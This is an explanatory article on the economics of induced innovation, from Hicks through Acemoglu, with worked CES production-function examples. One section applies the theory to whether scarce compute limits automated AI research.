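# Induced innovation: does scarcity of an input lead to inventions that save it?

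## Why a scarce input might steer invention

Induced innovation is invention whose direction changes because an input to production has become scarce or expensive. An input, which economists also call a "factor", is anything that goes into production, such as labour, energy, land, machinery or computing power. The British economist John Hicks wrote in a 1932 book on wages that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that it pushes inventors towards methods that use less of whatever has become relatively expensive.

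Hicks wanted to explain why the great majority of inventions seemed to him to save labour. Apart from wireless, he could name hardly any important ones that clearly saved capital. He thought this might be partly an illusion, since labour-saving inventions cause more social friction and so draw more attention. He also considered, but doubted, the possibility that the physical science of the previous two centuries simply lent itself to machinery. His own explanation was that capital had grown faster than labour in Europe for several centuries, labour had become relatively expensive, and inventors had responded. He called inventions that result from a change in relative prices "induced" and all others "autonomous". He assumed that autonomous inventions have no overall bias towards saving labour or capital in the long run, so adding induced inventions that save labour would produce the pattern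 he saw.

Hicks inferred this from one broad pattern and claimed little more than that it was consistent with the facts. He also did not explain why an inventor should care which input a new method saves. W. E. G. Salter later objected that a firm gains from any cut in cost, whichever input it saves.

### Substitution, adoption and invention

Suppose the price of diesel doubles for a haulage company. It can save diesel with methods it already knows, by driving its lorries more slowly and sending fewer of them out half empty. It can buy a more economical lorry that is already on the market. Or an engineer can invent a new engine that uses less diesel. All three responses reduce diesel use, but only the new engine is induced innovation.

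Hicks counted the search for new methods as one way an economy substitutes a cheap input for an expensive one, alongside wider use of known methods and a shift towards goods that need less of the expensive input. He also noted that some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, so they only ease the adjustment. But a search prompted by high prices may also find a method that would have been profitable at the old prices, had anyone known of it.

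The idea is hard to test because business records usually show how much of an input firms used and what they paid for it, and those two numbers look much the same under all three responses. Lau and Yotopoulos (1988), in *A Second Look at the Induced Innovation Hypothesis*, give an example. The high energy prices of the 1970s prompt someone to invent an energy-saving process, but energy is cheap again by the time it is ready, and nobody installs it. Induced innovation has occurred, but data on the firm's operations will not show it. Ten years later energy becomes expensive again and the firm installs the process. Energy use then drops faster than it did in earlier price rises, which looks like a burst of invention in the data, even though the process was invented years before.

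The problem is worse with many firms, because they adopt a new method at different times, so total energy use can keep falling for years because of one old invention. Lau and Yotopoulos concluded that a link between prices and input use can neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis without further assumptions. They saw the hypothesis as mainly about where research effort goes, but much of the evidence people cite for it is about what firms bought. They suggested comparing countries, which can reveal that a "new" method was already in use elsewhere, and using engineering or experimental data, which can include inventions that no firm has adopted.

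### Marginal product, cost share and the elasticity of substitution

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. A firm that minimises its costs buys inputs until another dollar would add the same output whichever input it was spent on, so inputs with a high marginal product have a high price. An input's cost share is the fraction of total cost spent on it.

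Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a firm minimises its costs and has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, an input's share of costs equals the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses one per cent more of that input. For example, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that computing power accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of an AI lab's research spending. At their central figure of 67 per cent, one per cent more computing power would add about 0.67 per cent to the lab's research effort.

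How much a shortage hurts firms depends on how easily they can replace the scarce input with others. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. Hicks introduced it in 1932 and Joan Robinson did so independently in 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. Suppose the price of energy rises by one per cent relative to that of labour. If σ is 0.5, firms cut their energy use per worker by half a per cent, which doesn't offset the higher price, so energy's share of costs rises. If σ is 2, they cut it by two per cent and energy's share falls. If σ is exactly 1, the shares don't change. Economists call two inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

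A formula that holds σ constant makes this easy to calculate. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function into economics in 1961, a history that Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, tells in detail. The version that matters here, which Acemoglu (2017), in *Economic Growth Lecture 12*, sets out, attaches a separate productivity term to each input. For inputs K and L and output Y:

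Y = ( γ(A_K K)^r + (1 − γ)(A_L L)^r )^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ, between zero and one, sets how much K matters relative to L. A_K and A_L are the productivity terms. If A_K doubles, each unit of K produces as much as two units did before. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the simpler Cobb–Douglas function, Y = (A_K K)^γ (A_L L)^(1 − γ).

Now fix K at 1, give the inputs equal weight, set both productivity terms to 1, and let L grow.

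| Amount of L (K stays at 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

When σ is 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however much L is added. When σ is 1 or 2, output has no ceiling. But in the row where L doubles, the three outputs are within a tenth of each other. An economist who has seen only small changes in the mix of inputs will therefore struggle to tell which value of σ is right, even though the outputs differ enormously after a hundredfold change.

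The fixed input, K, also becomes more valuable relative to L. When L reaches 100, K accounts for 99 per cent of cost at σ = 0.5, half at σ = 1 and 9 per cent at σ = 2. By Acemoglu's formula for relative marginal products, one more unit of K is then worth 10,000, 100 and ten times as much as one more unit of L, respectively. In Hicks's terms, this price ratio spurs invention. Raising A_K can relieve the scarcity. In the σ = 0.5 column, with L at 100, doubling L raises output only from 1.98 to 1.99, while doubling A_K raises it to 3.92, the same as adding a second unit of K.

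### AI research with a fixed stock of chips

AI research has two main inputs of this kind. Cognitive labour is the thinking done by people or AI systems. Research compute is the computing power for experiments and training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a CES function whose output is research effort, which improves algorithms.

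"Compute" can mean the chips that run AI researchers or the chips that run experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the chips that run AI researchers supply cognitive labour, and the scarce input is the separate stock used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the chips that run the researchers and warns that his results do not cover a shortage of experimental compute. A real lab can move chips between these uses, so it partly chooses which one runs short.

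The compute-bottleneck argument is that a shortage of chips would limit AI research even if AI systems supplied abundant labour. Once AI systems can do the whole job of an AI researcher, developers could soon run orders of magnitude more of them than there are leading human researchers, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). But testing an idea in machine learning usually means training a model, which takes chips. If cognitive labour and research compute are gross complements, the supply of compute limits how much the new researchers can add. With compute fixed, equal weights on the two inputs and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, a millionfold increase in cognitive labour only doubles the pace of research. Better planning of experiments helps up to a point, but progress then slows because each new idea is harder to find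 than the last and takes more experiments.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates it for a range of values, again with equal weights. A σ of about 0.71, close to one estimate for American manufacturing, caps research at roughly six times its present pace. The cap rises to 32 times at about 0.83 and to over a thousand times at about 0.91. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, and of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, one is above 1 and the other is below it.

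All of these ceilings assume that A_K, the productivity of a unit of research compute, stays fixed. But millions of automated researchers with too few chips would have strong reason to look for compute-saving methods, which reach a given research result or model performance with less computing power. Forethought is optimistic that they could invent their way around the shortage. It argues that research needs experiments, and that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. It also borrows a conjecture from the economist Charles Jones that inputs look like complements in the short run because production methods suit the old mix, and become easier to substitute once people have invented methods that suit the new one. This is a modern version of Hicks's idea, but it is still a conjecture, and Whitfill and Wu describe a case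 in which it would fail. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest models, and better algorithms enlarge those models as fast as they stretch the research budget, the number of useful experiments does not rise.

Compute-saving methods do exist. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on its basic text-prediction task fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But the supply of AI chips grew very fast over much of that period, so the fall does not show that scarcity caused it. Some or all of those methods may have been what Hicks called autonomous. The narrower question for induced innovation is whether, when chips become scarcer relative to thinking, more of the new methods save compute than would have otherwise.

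### How economists measure invention

To test whether scarcity of an input leads to inventions that save it, economists have to count inventions, or at least detect them, and sort them by the input they save. They have four main ways of doing this, and all of them leave something out.

Patents are an obvious first source of evidence because patent offices sort applications by technical class and date. A researcher can check whether filings for, say, efficient engines multiply after the oil price rises. A patent is supposed to cover something new, so patents distinguish invention from adoption better than data on input use do. But many inventors keep their work secret or publish it without a patent, a handful of patents are worth more than thousands of others, and a technical class often shows what a device does without showing which input it saves. Patents are a particularly poor guide to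 AI research, where a useful training technique may appear in a public paper or stay secret within a company.

Research spending shows where effort goes, which is close to what Lau and Yotopoulos thought the hypothesis was about. It doesn't show whether the effort succeeded, and they stressed that the results of a search are partly random. Spending also misses ideas that come free from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill had this problem when measuring the research behind language models. Counts of papers on language processing leave out "residual connections", a design feature taken from computer vision, while figures on staff and chips at AI companies leave out academic research.

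Other studies measure how much electricity the refrigerators on sale use, or how far a car goes on a litre of petrol. These measures include improvements that nobody patented, but miss inventions that never went on sale and changes in how a factory makes an otherwise unchanged product. Averages can also mislead, since average fuel economy improves when buyers switch to smaller cars.

The last approach is to infer the productivity terms, A_K and A_L, from data on output, inputs and prices. The economist fits a production function and attributes to technology whatever the inputs and prices cannot explain. The result depends on the assumed σ. Suppose energy becomes ten per cent more expensive relative to labour and energy use per worker falls by about ten per cent. If σ is 1, ordinary substitution accounts for the whole fall, but if σ is 0.5, it accounts for only half, and the rest looks like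 energy-saving technology. Lau and Yotopoulos listed this confusion between substitution and invention as one reason to distrust such tests. Another was economies of scale, which can also change the mix of inputs without any invention.

AI researchers have their own version of the inferred term, called algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute a newer system needs to match an older one. Forethought points out that this measure leaves out new abilities. ChatGPT, for example, was far more useful in conversation than the model underneath it. The measure can also mislead about what caused a gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the measured gain may come from better training data, and that much of it may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. To the extent that this is right, some of what looks like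 a compute-saving invention is a result of having more compute.

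## Early theories of induced innovation and the objections to them

In 1960, Salter published an objection to Hicks that many economists accepted. If wages rise, a firm that minimises its costs uses fewer workers until a dollar spent on labour again adds as much output as a dollar spent on anything else. Labour is then no more expensive than other inputs relative to what it produces, so high wages give the firm no particular reason to look for inventions that save labour. The firm wants to cut total cost, and Salter wrote that "whether this is achieved by saving labour or capital is irrelevant" (quoted in Thirtle and Ruttan, 1986, *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*).

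Stiglitz (2006), in *Samuelson and the Factor Bias of Technological Change*, finds a puzzle in the view that Americans invented labour-saving machines because workers were scarce. In standard theory, wages adjust until the demand for workers equals the supply, so there is no shortage, and wages are high only because workers are productive. But if firms struggle to fill vacancies or keep staff, labour costs them more than the wage.

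Fellner (1962), in *Does the Market Direct the Relative Factor-Saving Effects of Technological Progress?*, had offered a similar answer to Salter's objection. He agreed with Salter as long as a firm can hire as much of each input as it likes at the going price. In a tight labour market, though, a firm has to offer better terms to attract more workers, so it gains from inventions that reduce its need to hire. Fellner added that when labour becomes more expensive, some labour-saving methods that inventors found earlier become profitable, but this is closer to adoption than to induced innovation.

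### Ahmad's curve of possible techniques

Syed Ahmad published a simpler reply in 1966, which does not depend on tight markets or forecasts of rising wages. Suppose a weaving firm can afford to develop one new loom. Its present loom needs nine hours of labour and nine hours of machine time for each bolt of cloth. Its engineers could design a loom that needs four hours of labour and eight of machine time, or one that needs eight of labour and four of machine time. If both inputs cost $10 an hour, either design cuts the cost of a bolt from $180 to $120. If the wage rises to $15, a bolt costs $225 on the old loom, $140 on the new loom that needs less labour and $160 on the other. Salter was right that the firm would welcome either loom, but it can develop only one, and the wage determines which saves more money.

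Ahmad represented the techniques a firm could develop with a given amount of research as a curve. Each technique, once developed, leaves little room to substitute between labour and capital, but the curve as a whole leaves more. The firm develops the technique that is cheapest at current prices. By the next period knowledge has advanced, and the firm chooses from a new curve on which every technique needs less input. If labour has become more expensive and the curve has moved evenly, the firm chooses a technique that uses relatively less labour. The curve could also move unevenly, so that new techniques saved labour even at constant prices, a possibility Hicks had assumed away. Binswanger (1972), in *Induced Innovation*, adds that prices can affect the direction of invention very little if the curve offers hardly more room for substitution than the individual techniques do.

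Thirtle and Ruttan think Salter's disagreement with Hicks was about words. Salter counted every design that engineers could produce with existing scientific knowledge as already available. By his definition, the weaving firm's choice between two looms that nobody has built is ordinary substitution. The wage still influences what the engineers build, whether the choice is called substitution or innovation.

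### The cost and yield of research

In Ahmad's model, a firm has a fixed research budget and compares techniques that cost the same to develop. Kamien and Schwartz (1968), in *Optimal "Induced" Technical Change*, also kept the budget fixed but let some kinds of technical change cost more than others. They found that the best choice depends on those costs and the firm's initial technology, as well as on input prices. Binswanger (1974), in *A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation*, also let the firm choose how much research to do.

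Binswanger started from Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev's description of plant breeding, in which each trial is a draw from a range of possible yields and the breeder keeps only the best plant. Each additional trial raises the best yield the breeder can expect, but by less than the one before. In his model, a firm planning a new factory can pay for two lines of research, one that mainly saves labour and one that mainly saves capital. The firm continues each line until another trial would cost as much as it could be expected to save over the life of the factory. Spending on labour-saving research therefore depends on the factory's future wage bill, the price of research and how productive the research is. A higher interest rate reduces this spending because it makes future wages count for less today.

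Binswanger found, to his surprise, that more expensive labour doesn't always make technical change more labour-saving. In his example, each line of research that saves one input also saves the other, at half the rate. He holds the cost of capital at 1 and raises the cost of labour.

| Cost of labour | Cut in capital per unit of output | Cut in labour per unit of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
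| 2 | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| 4 | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| 6 | 71.3% | 72.3% |

When the cost of labour doubles, the firm saves more labour than capital, as Hicks would have expected. But as the cost rises further, the gap between the two savings shrinks from more than two percentage points to about one. By then the firm has done so much of the mainly labour-saving research that further trials yield little. The other line of research, which also saves some labour, still has more left to discover.

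This cannot happen if the research budget is fixed, because the two lines of research then compete for the same money, and more expensive labour always shifts some of it towards saving labour. It also cannot happen if each line saves one input only by using more of the other. Hicks's prediction is therefore most likely to hold where research effort is limited or where inventors face a real trade-off between inputs.

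### Kennedy's frontier and constant cost shares

Charles Kennedy refereed Ahmad's paper for the *Economic Journal*, which at first rejected it. Kennedy's 1964 article began as a comment on that paper and came out two years before Ahmad's revised version, as Hayami and Ruttan (1993) recount in *Induced Technical and Institutional Change Evaluation and Reassessment*. Kennedy wanted to explain why labour's and capital's shares of income had stayed fairly stable even though capital had grown much faster than the workforce.

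He assumed that invention augments inputs, which means that it raises their productivity terms. Suppose labour accounts for a share s of a firm's costs and capital for the rest. If s is 0.6, augmenting labour by one per cent cuts the cost of a unit of output by about 0.6 per cent, and augmenting capital by one per cent cuts it by about 0.4 per cent. Let a and b be the yearly percentage rates at which invention augments labour and capital. At given input prices:

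yearly percentage fall in unit cost = s·a + (1 − s)·b

The firm maximises this sum, but it has to trade a against b. Kennedy's innovation possibilities frontier gives the highest a available for each b. It slopes downwards and grows steeper, because each further gain in b requires giving up more of a than the one before. The firm chooses the point where the gain from slightly more b equals the loss from slightly less a, which is where the slope of the frontier equals −(1 − s)/s. The firm augments labour more when labour's share of cost is larger.

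If, for example, the frontier is a = 2 − 0.5b − 0.25b², a small increase in b reduces a by (0.5 + 0.5b) times that increase. The firm therefore picks the b at which 0.5 + 0.5b equals (1 − s)/s. When labour's share, s, is one half, b is 1 and a is 1.25. If capital per worker grows by 2 per cent a year, effective capital per worker (capital per worker multiplied by its productivity term) then grows by about 3 per cent a year, while effective labour per worker grows by only 1.25 per cent.

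| Labour's cost share | Labour augmentation, a | Capital augmentation, b | Growth of effective capital minus growth of effective labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 2% | 4 points |
| 50% | 1.25% | 1% | 1.75 points |
| 60% | 1.81% | 0.33% | 0.53 points |
| 66.7% | 2% | 0% | 0 |

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1, labour's growing scarcity raises its share of income from one half. Firms then put more effort into augmenting labour, and the gap between the growth rates of effective capital and effective labour narrows. When labour's share reaches two-thirds, invention augments only labour, effective labour grows as fast as effective capital, and the shares stop changing. With σ at 0.5, labour's share takes about 40 years to rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

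The final share depends only on the frontier. Where b is zero, a small increase in b reduces a by half as much, so firms stay at that point only if labour's share is twice capital's.

Paul Samuelson, as well as Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps, put Kennedy's rule into a standard model of economic growth, in which saving determines how fast capital accumulates. Their models implied that technology augments only labour in the long run, which growth theorists had previously had to assume because their models could not produce steady growth otherwise. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, explains that an economy can obtain more effective capital by saving or by inventing, but with a fixed workforce it can obtain more effective labour only by inventing. Saving therefore ends up supplying the capital, and all invention goes to augmenting labour.

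Drandakis and Phelps also showed that the economy reaches this state as long as σ is below 1. With σ above 1, labour's share in the example would fall from one half as effective labour lagged behind. By the time the share reached 40 per cent, firms would have stopped augmenting labour altogether, and the share would keep falling. Even with σ below 1, the economy can oscillate as it converges, as it does in the full-employment version in *Unemployment and Innovation*.

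### Price changes and cost shares as triggers

According to Binswanger's 1972 review, Hicks and Ahmad held that changes in relative prices trigger induced innovation, while Kennedy and Samuelson held that the level of cost shares does. If wages stay the same relative to the price of capital for ten years, Ahmad's theory predicts no induced shift towards saving labour, but Kennedy's predicts that firms will keep augmenting mainly labour if it makes up most of their costs. If the price of a minor raw material triples but the material still accounts for only one per cent of cost, Ahmad's theory predicts a shift towards saving it, while Kennedy's gives the material almost no weight.

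When an input becomes more expensive, its share of cost rises only if σ is below 1. The two triggers therefore usually push innovation in the same direction when σ is below 1 and in opposite directions when it is above 1.

In Binswanger's own model, two years later, the firm responds to the total amount it expects to spend on the input, which combines price and quantity. The model implied that price and cost share were both incomplete as triggers. Price alone leaves out how much of the input the firm uses, and cost share leaves out the size of the firm's output, which determines how many dollars a given percentage saving is worth. Neither accounts for the cost of the research.

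Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, credits Samuelson with a further complication. If labour makes up 70 to 80 per cent of cost, inventors may find more ways to economise on it. Cost shares would then affect the position of the frontier as well as the firm's choice along it. In one version of Samuelson's model with this feature, invention no longer tends to augment labour rather than capital.

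### Nordhaus's criticism

Firms in Kennedy's model choose a direction for invention, but no one in the model does or pays for research. William Nordhaus attacked the theory in 1973 partly for this reason. Earlier economists had left technical change unexplained, and Kennedy derived it from a frontier that he did not explain either.

Adding researchers to the model is difficult. With constant returns to scale, paying labour and capital their marginal products uses up all of a competitive firm's revenue, leaving nothing to pay for research. Research also favours large firms, because a new design costs the same to develop however many units a firm makes with it. The largest firm could undercut all the others, and competition would break down. Thirtle and Ruttan report that Nordhaus had argued in earlier work that competition survives in such a model more or less only if "a new book of blueprints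 falls from the sky every period". Otherwise a government has to do the research and give away the results, or the theory has to allow for monopoly.

Nordhaus also asked why the frontier should stay where it is. In the example above, firms augment labour by 2 per cent a year for ever without it becoming any harder. Drandakis and Phelps had already noted this problem, crediting Gary Becker. Nordhaus showed that if past progress does affect the frontier, steady growth requires changes in scientific knowledge from outside the model to favour pure labour augmentation, which is close to what growth theorists had assumed before Kennedy.

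Binswanger's 1972 review had made a related point, using an argument from Ahmad. Assuming that the frontier does not depend on past progress amounts to assuming that σ equals 1 in the long run, once firms have had time to develop new techniques. Cost shares are then stable whether inventors respond to prices or to shares. Kennedy's explanation of constant shares therefore depended largely on the shape he assumed for the frontier.

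Binswanger tried to derive the frontier from actual research processes and concluded in 1974 that economists should abandon it. The frontier would stay fixed only under conditions he considered absurd, such as research never using up its opportunities and scientists' pay not rising while other wages grew.

These criticisms were hard to answer because theorists had no standard model of an economy in which private firms pay for inventions. Thirtle and Ruttan add that Kennedy's models were poorly suited to empirical tests. Meanwhile, agricultural economists took up Ahmad's version, and from 1981 onwards Kennedy's frontier was used in models of growth cycles, which Tavani and Zamparelli (2013) review in *Endogenous Technical Change, Employment and Distribution in the Goodwin Model*. Mainstream theorists returned to the question only in the 1990s, after Paul Romer and others had modelled inventors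 as monopolists who recover the cost of research by selling machines for more than they cost to make. Acemoglu answered Nordhaus with a model of this kind, in which inventors choose which input their machines will serve according to the profit they expect.

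## Augmenting an input, favouring it and saving it

Suppose a bakery buys an oven that bakes twice as fast as its old one. The new oven augments capital, because one oven now does the work of two. But bakers still have to shape the loaves, and the bakery may now have more oven capacity than they can fill. It would then pay more than before for another baker and less for another oven, so an invention that augmented capital would have favoured labour.

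The terms "capital-saving" and "labour-saving" have several meanings. An invention favours an input, or is biased towards it, if it raises that input's marginal product relative to the other's. An invention can augment an input without favouring it. An invention is strongly saving of an input if it lowers that input's marginal product in absolute terms, so that firms would pay less for another unit than before.

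From the 1930s to the 1970s, economists argued about how to classify inventions, according to Besomi's *The origin of a wild-goose chase*. In *Distribution and Economic Progress*, the chapter of his 1932 book that introduced induced inventions, Hicks called an invention labour-saving if it raised the marginal product of capital by a larger proportion than that of labour. He also considered a stricter definition, which he developed from one by Arthur Pigou, under which a labour-saving invention lowers the marginal product of labour. He rejected it because inventions that raise both marginal products, possibly the majority, would all count as neutral even though some favour capital and others favour labour, and he wanted to explain how income is divided between the two.

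Acemoglu (2010) returned to the stricter definition in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*. He showed that a shortage of labour can speed up technical progress or slow it down, depending on whether the technology meets that definition.

### Why augmenting one input can favour the other

The CES function gives a precise condition for what happened in the bakery. With r = (σ − 1)/σ, as before, the marginal products of the two inputs are:

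MP_K = γ · A_K^r · K^(r − 1) · Y^(1 − r)

MP_L = (1 − γ) · A_L^r · L^(r − 1) · Y^(1 − r)

Dividing one by the other removes output, Y, and leaves the relative marginal product:

MP_K / MP_L = [γ/(1 − γ)] · (A_K/A_L)^((σ − 1)/σ) · (K/L)^(−1/σ)

The exponent on K/L is always negative, so more capital makes capital cheaper relative to labour. The exponent on A_K/A_L changes sign at σ = 1. When σ is above 1, a rise in A_K favours capital, the input it augments. When σ is below 1, it favours labour. When σ is exactly 1, it favours neither.

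The table shows what happens when A_K doubles. Both inputs stay at 1 unit and have equal weights, and A_L stays at 1. Before the invention, output is 1 and both marginal products are 0.5, whatever the value of σ.

| σ | Output after A_K doubles | Marginal product of K | Marginal product of L | MP_K relative to MP_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
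| 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.41 |

Each machine now does twice as much work, which makes it more valuable. But the economy also has twice as much machine work for the same number of workers, which makes each unit of machine work less valuable. At σ = 0.5, the price of a unit of machine work relative to labour falls to a quarter of its old level, so a machine that does two units is worth half as much as before, relative to a worker. At σ = 2, the relative price falls only to 0.71 of its old level, so the machine is worth 1.41 times as much as before, relative to a worker.

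The same reversal applies to labour. In Kennedy's model with σ below 1, inventions that augment labour favour capital and so limit labour's share of income.

The invention augments capital and favours labour at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8. The marginal product of capital rises from 0.5 to 0.64 at σ = 0.8 but falls to 0.44 at σ = 0.5, so the invention is strongly capital-saving only at σ = 0.5.

### When an augmented input becomes less valuable

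Suppose A_L rises by one per cent while the amounts of capital and labour stay the same. Output rises by s_L per cent, where s_L is labour's cost share. Since payments to the two inputs use up the whole of output under constant returns, the average percentage change in their marginal products, weighted by cost shares, must also be s_L. The formula for relative marginal products adds that MP_L changes by (σ − 1)/σ per cent relative to MP_K. Solving the two equations, with s_K for capital's share, gives:

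percentage change in MP_L = 1 − s_K/σ

percentage change in MP_K = s_L/σ

The first expression is negative only if σ is less than s_K. Technology that augments an input therefore strongly saves that input only when σ is below the other input's cost share. The second expression is always positive, so with constant returns, augmenting one input never lowers the marginal product of the other.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, derive the same condition and apply typical values to it. Most estimates of σ between capital and labour lie between 0.5 and 1, and capital's share is between 0.3 and 0.4. With these values, a one per cent rise in A_L raises the wage by 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. Labour-augmenting technology could be strongly labour-saving only if capital and labour were harder to substitute than most estimates imply.

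The test is much easier to pass for an input that makes up a small part of costs. If fuel accounts for 5 per cent of costs, fuel-augmenting technology is strongly fuel-saving at any σ below 0.95. At σ = 0.5, a one per cent rise in fuel's productivity term lowers the marginal product of fuel by 0.9 per cent. Fuel-augmenting technology can therefore be strongly fuel-saving even when labour-augmenting technology, at the same σ, is not strongly labour-saving.

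In the table above, capital and labour each start with half of total cost, so at σ = 0.5 the first small rise in A_K leaves the marginal product of capital unchanged. As A_K increases further, labour's share rises above σ, towards two-thirds, and the marginal product of capital starts to fall.

This result depends on constant returns to capital and labour. Acemoglu considers an economy with a third input, such as land, in fixed supply. Doubling capital and labour then less than doubles output, and capital-augmenting technology can lower the marginal product of labour if capital and labour are easy enough to substitute for each other. If doubling both raises output by only 41 per cent, for example, the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, has to exceed 2 for this to happen.

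### Scarcity and the pace of invention

Hicks made a prediction about the direction of invention, but in 2010 Acemoglu asked about its pace, meaning whether a shortage of labour leads to technology that would let the economy produce more from the same inputs. He proved that scarcity of an input speeds up technical advance if technology is strongly saving of that input, and slows it if advances raise the input's marginal product.

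A workshop, for example, can keep its old method, install a machine that replaces some of its workers, or give every worker a better tool.

| Method | Output with 10 workers | Output with 9 workers | Marginal product of the tenth worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Replacement machine | 110 | 105 | 5 |
| Better tool | 110 | 101 | 9 |

Suppose a machine lowers the marginal product of a workshop's tenth worker from 8 units of output to 5, which makes it strongly labour-saving. It adds 10 units of output with ten workers and 13 with nine. If it costs the equivalent of 12 units to develop, an inventor who can collect the whole gain will develop it only when workers are scarce. Now suppose a tool raises the tenth worker's marginal product from 8 to 9. It adds 10 units with ten workers but only 9 with nine, so if it costs 9.5 units to develop, the same inventor will develop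 it only when workers are plentiful.

The machine lowers the value of the tenth worker by 3 units, and losing that worker raises the value of the machine by the same 3 units. The two changes are equal for any four such outputs, because both come from the same sum. Acemoglu's proof applies this equality to small changes.

In his main model, a monopolist develops a technology and sells machines that embody it to competitive producers. The number θ (theta) measures how advanced the technology is, and C(θ) is the cost of developing it. G(L, Z, θ) is the part of production that depends on labour, L, on all other inputs, Z, and on the technology. Producers buy machines in proportion to G, and in suitable units the monopolist's profit is:

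G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ)

The monopolist raises θ until the gain from a slightly better technology, G_θ, equals the extra cost of developing it. If labour becomes scarcer, θ changes only if the shortage alters that gain. The size of the response is:

dθ/dL = G_Lθ / (C″(θ) − G_θθ)

The denominator is positive, because each further improvement costs more than the last and adds no more than the last. The answer therefore depends on the sign of the cross-derivative, G_Lθ, which measures how an extra worker changes the gain from better technology and, since the order of differentiation doesn't matter, how better technology changes the marginal product of labour. If G_Lθ is negative, technology is strongly labour-saving and a smaller workforce raises θ, whereas if it is positive, a smaller workforce lowers θ.

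The theorem gives no clear answer when technology has several parts that work against each other, since a shortage might encourage progress on one part and so make another less worth improving. The answer is also unclear when some parts are strongly labour-saving and others raise the marginal product of labour.

A labour shortage can encourage machines that lower the marginal product of labour or discourage tools that raise it. Either way, it leaves technology less favourable to labour than it would otherwise have been, a result known as weak equilibrium bias. Hicks could therefore be right about the direction of invention even in an economy where labour shortages slow technological progress.

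Together, the theorem and the cost-share test predict that a shortage of workers will usually slow the development of labour-augmenting technology, since σ is usually above capital's share. A shortage of fuel would speed up fuel-augmenting technology over a much wider range of σ, up to 0.95 in the example above.

### Better tools and machines that replace workers

In a Cobb–Douglas economy with fixed exponents, labour shortages always discourage technical advance. Acemoglu writes the function as G = H(Z, θ) · L^β, where β is between 0 and 1. The marginal product of labour is then βG/L, so an advance that raises output by 10 per cent also raises the marginal product of labour by 10 per cent. A 10 per cent gain is worth less to the innovator when there are fewer workers and output is lower. Most models of economic growth make the same prediction, because a smaller workforce means a smaller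 market for new technology.

Acemoglu and Restrepo model production as a range of tasks, all of which workers can do and some of which machines can do. Automation is an invention that lets machines do more of the tasks. If σ between tasks is 1, the model produces a Cobb–Douglas function whose exponents on capital and labour are the fractions of tasks that machines and workers do. Automation therefore changes the exponents, which the ordinary Cobb–Douglas model holds fixed.

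The marginal product of labour equals labour's share of output multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts labour's share from 60 to 55 per cent, the wage falls unless output per worker rises by more than 9 per cent. The inventions most likely to lower wages are therefore those that Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so", which are just good enough to replace workers but save firms little money, so output hardly rises. In one of their examples, σ is 0.7 and machines are as productive as workers at every task. Automation then lowers the wage if the capital stock is worth between 2 and 6.5 times a year's output. The US capital stock is worth about 3 times a year's output.

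A better machine for a task that machines already do augments capital, and with constant returns it raises the wage. If a mill weaves by machine but finishes its cloth by hand, a faster loom makes the finishers more valuable, while a machine that finishes cloth replaces them.

Automation therefore tends to be strongly labour-saving, and labour shortages tend to encourage it, though Acemoglu found that this is not guaranteed. In his basic model of machines replacing labour, where σ between tasks is above 1, the result holds if labour's share of income is small or if a slightly better technology costs little to develop. In a variant with a fixed input such as land, it always holds.

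Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, report a pattern that fits this contrast. Ageing populations, which have fewer young and middle-aged workers, adopted more automation, but ageing had no effect on the adoption of tools that seem to augment labour more broadly, such as manual machine tools and computers.

Wages have risen enormously over the long history of technical progress, which is hard to reconcile with inventions that lower the marginal product of labour. Acemoglu accepts that this makes it more natural to think of technology as raising labour's marginal product. But he also builds a model in which inventions lower labour's marginal product and wages still rise over time. In each period, firms that replace more labour with machines push the wage down, but they also add to a common stock of knowledge that makes all firms more productive in later periods.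 An economy with scarce labour replaces more of it, and its output and wages then grow faster.

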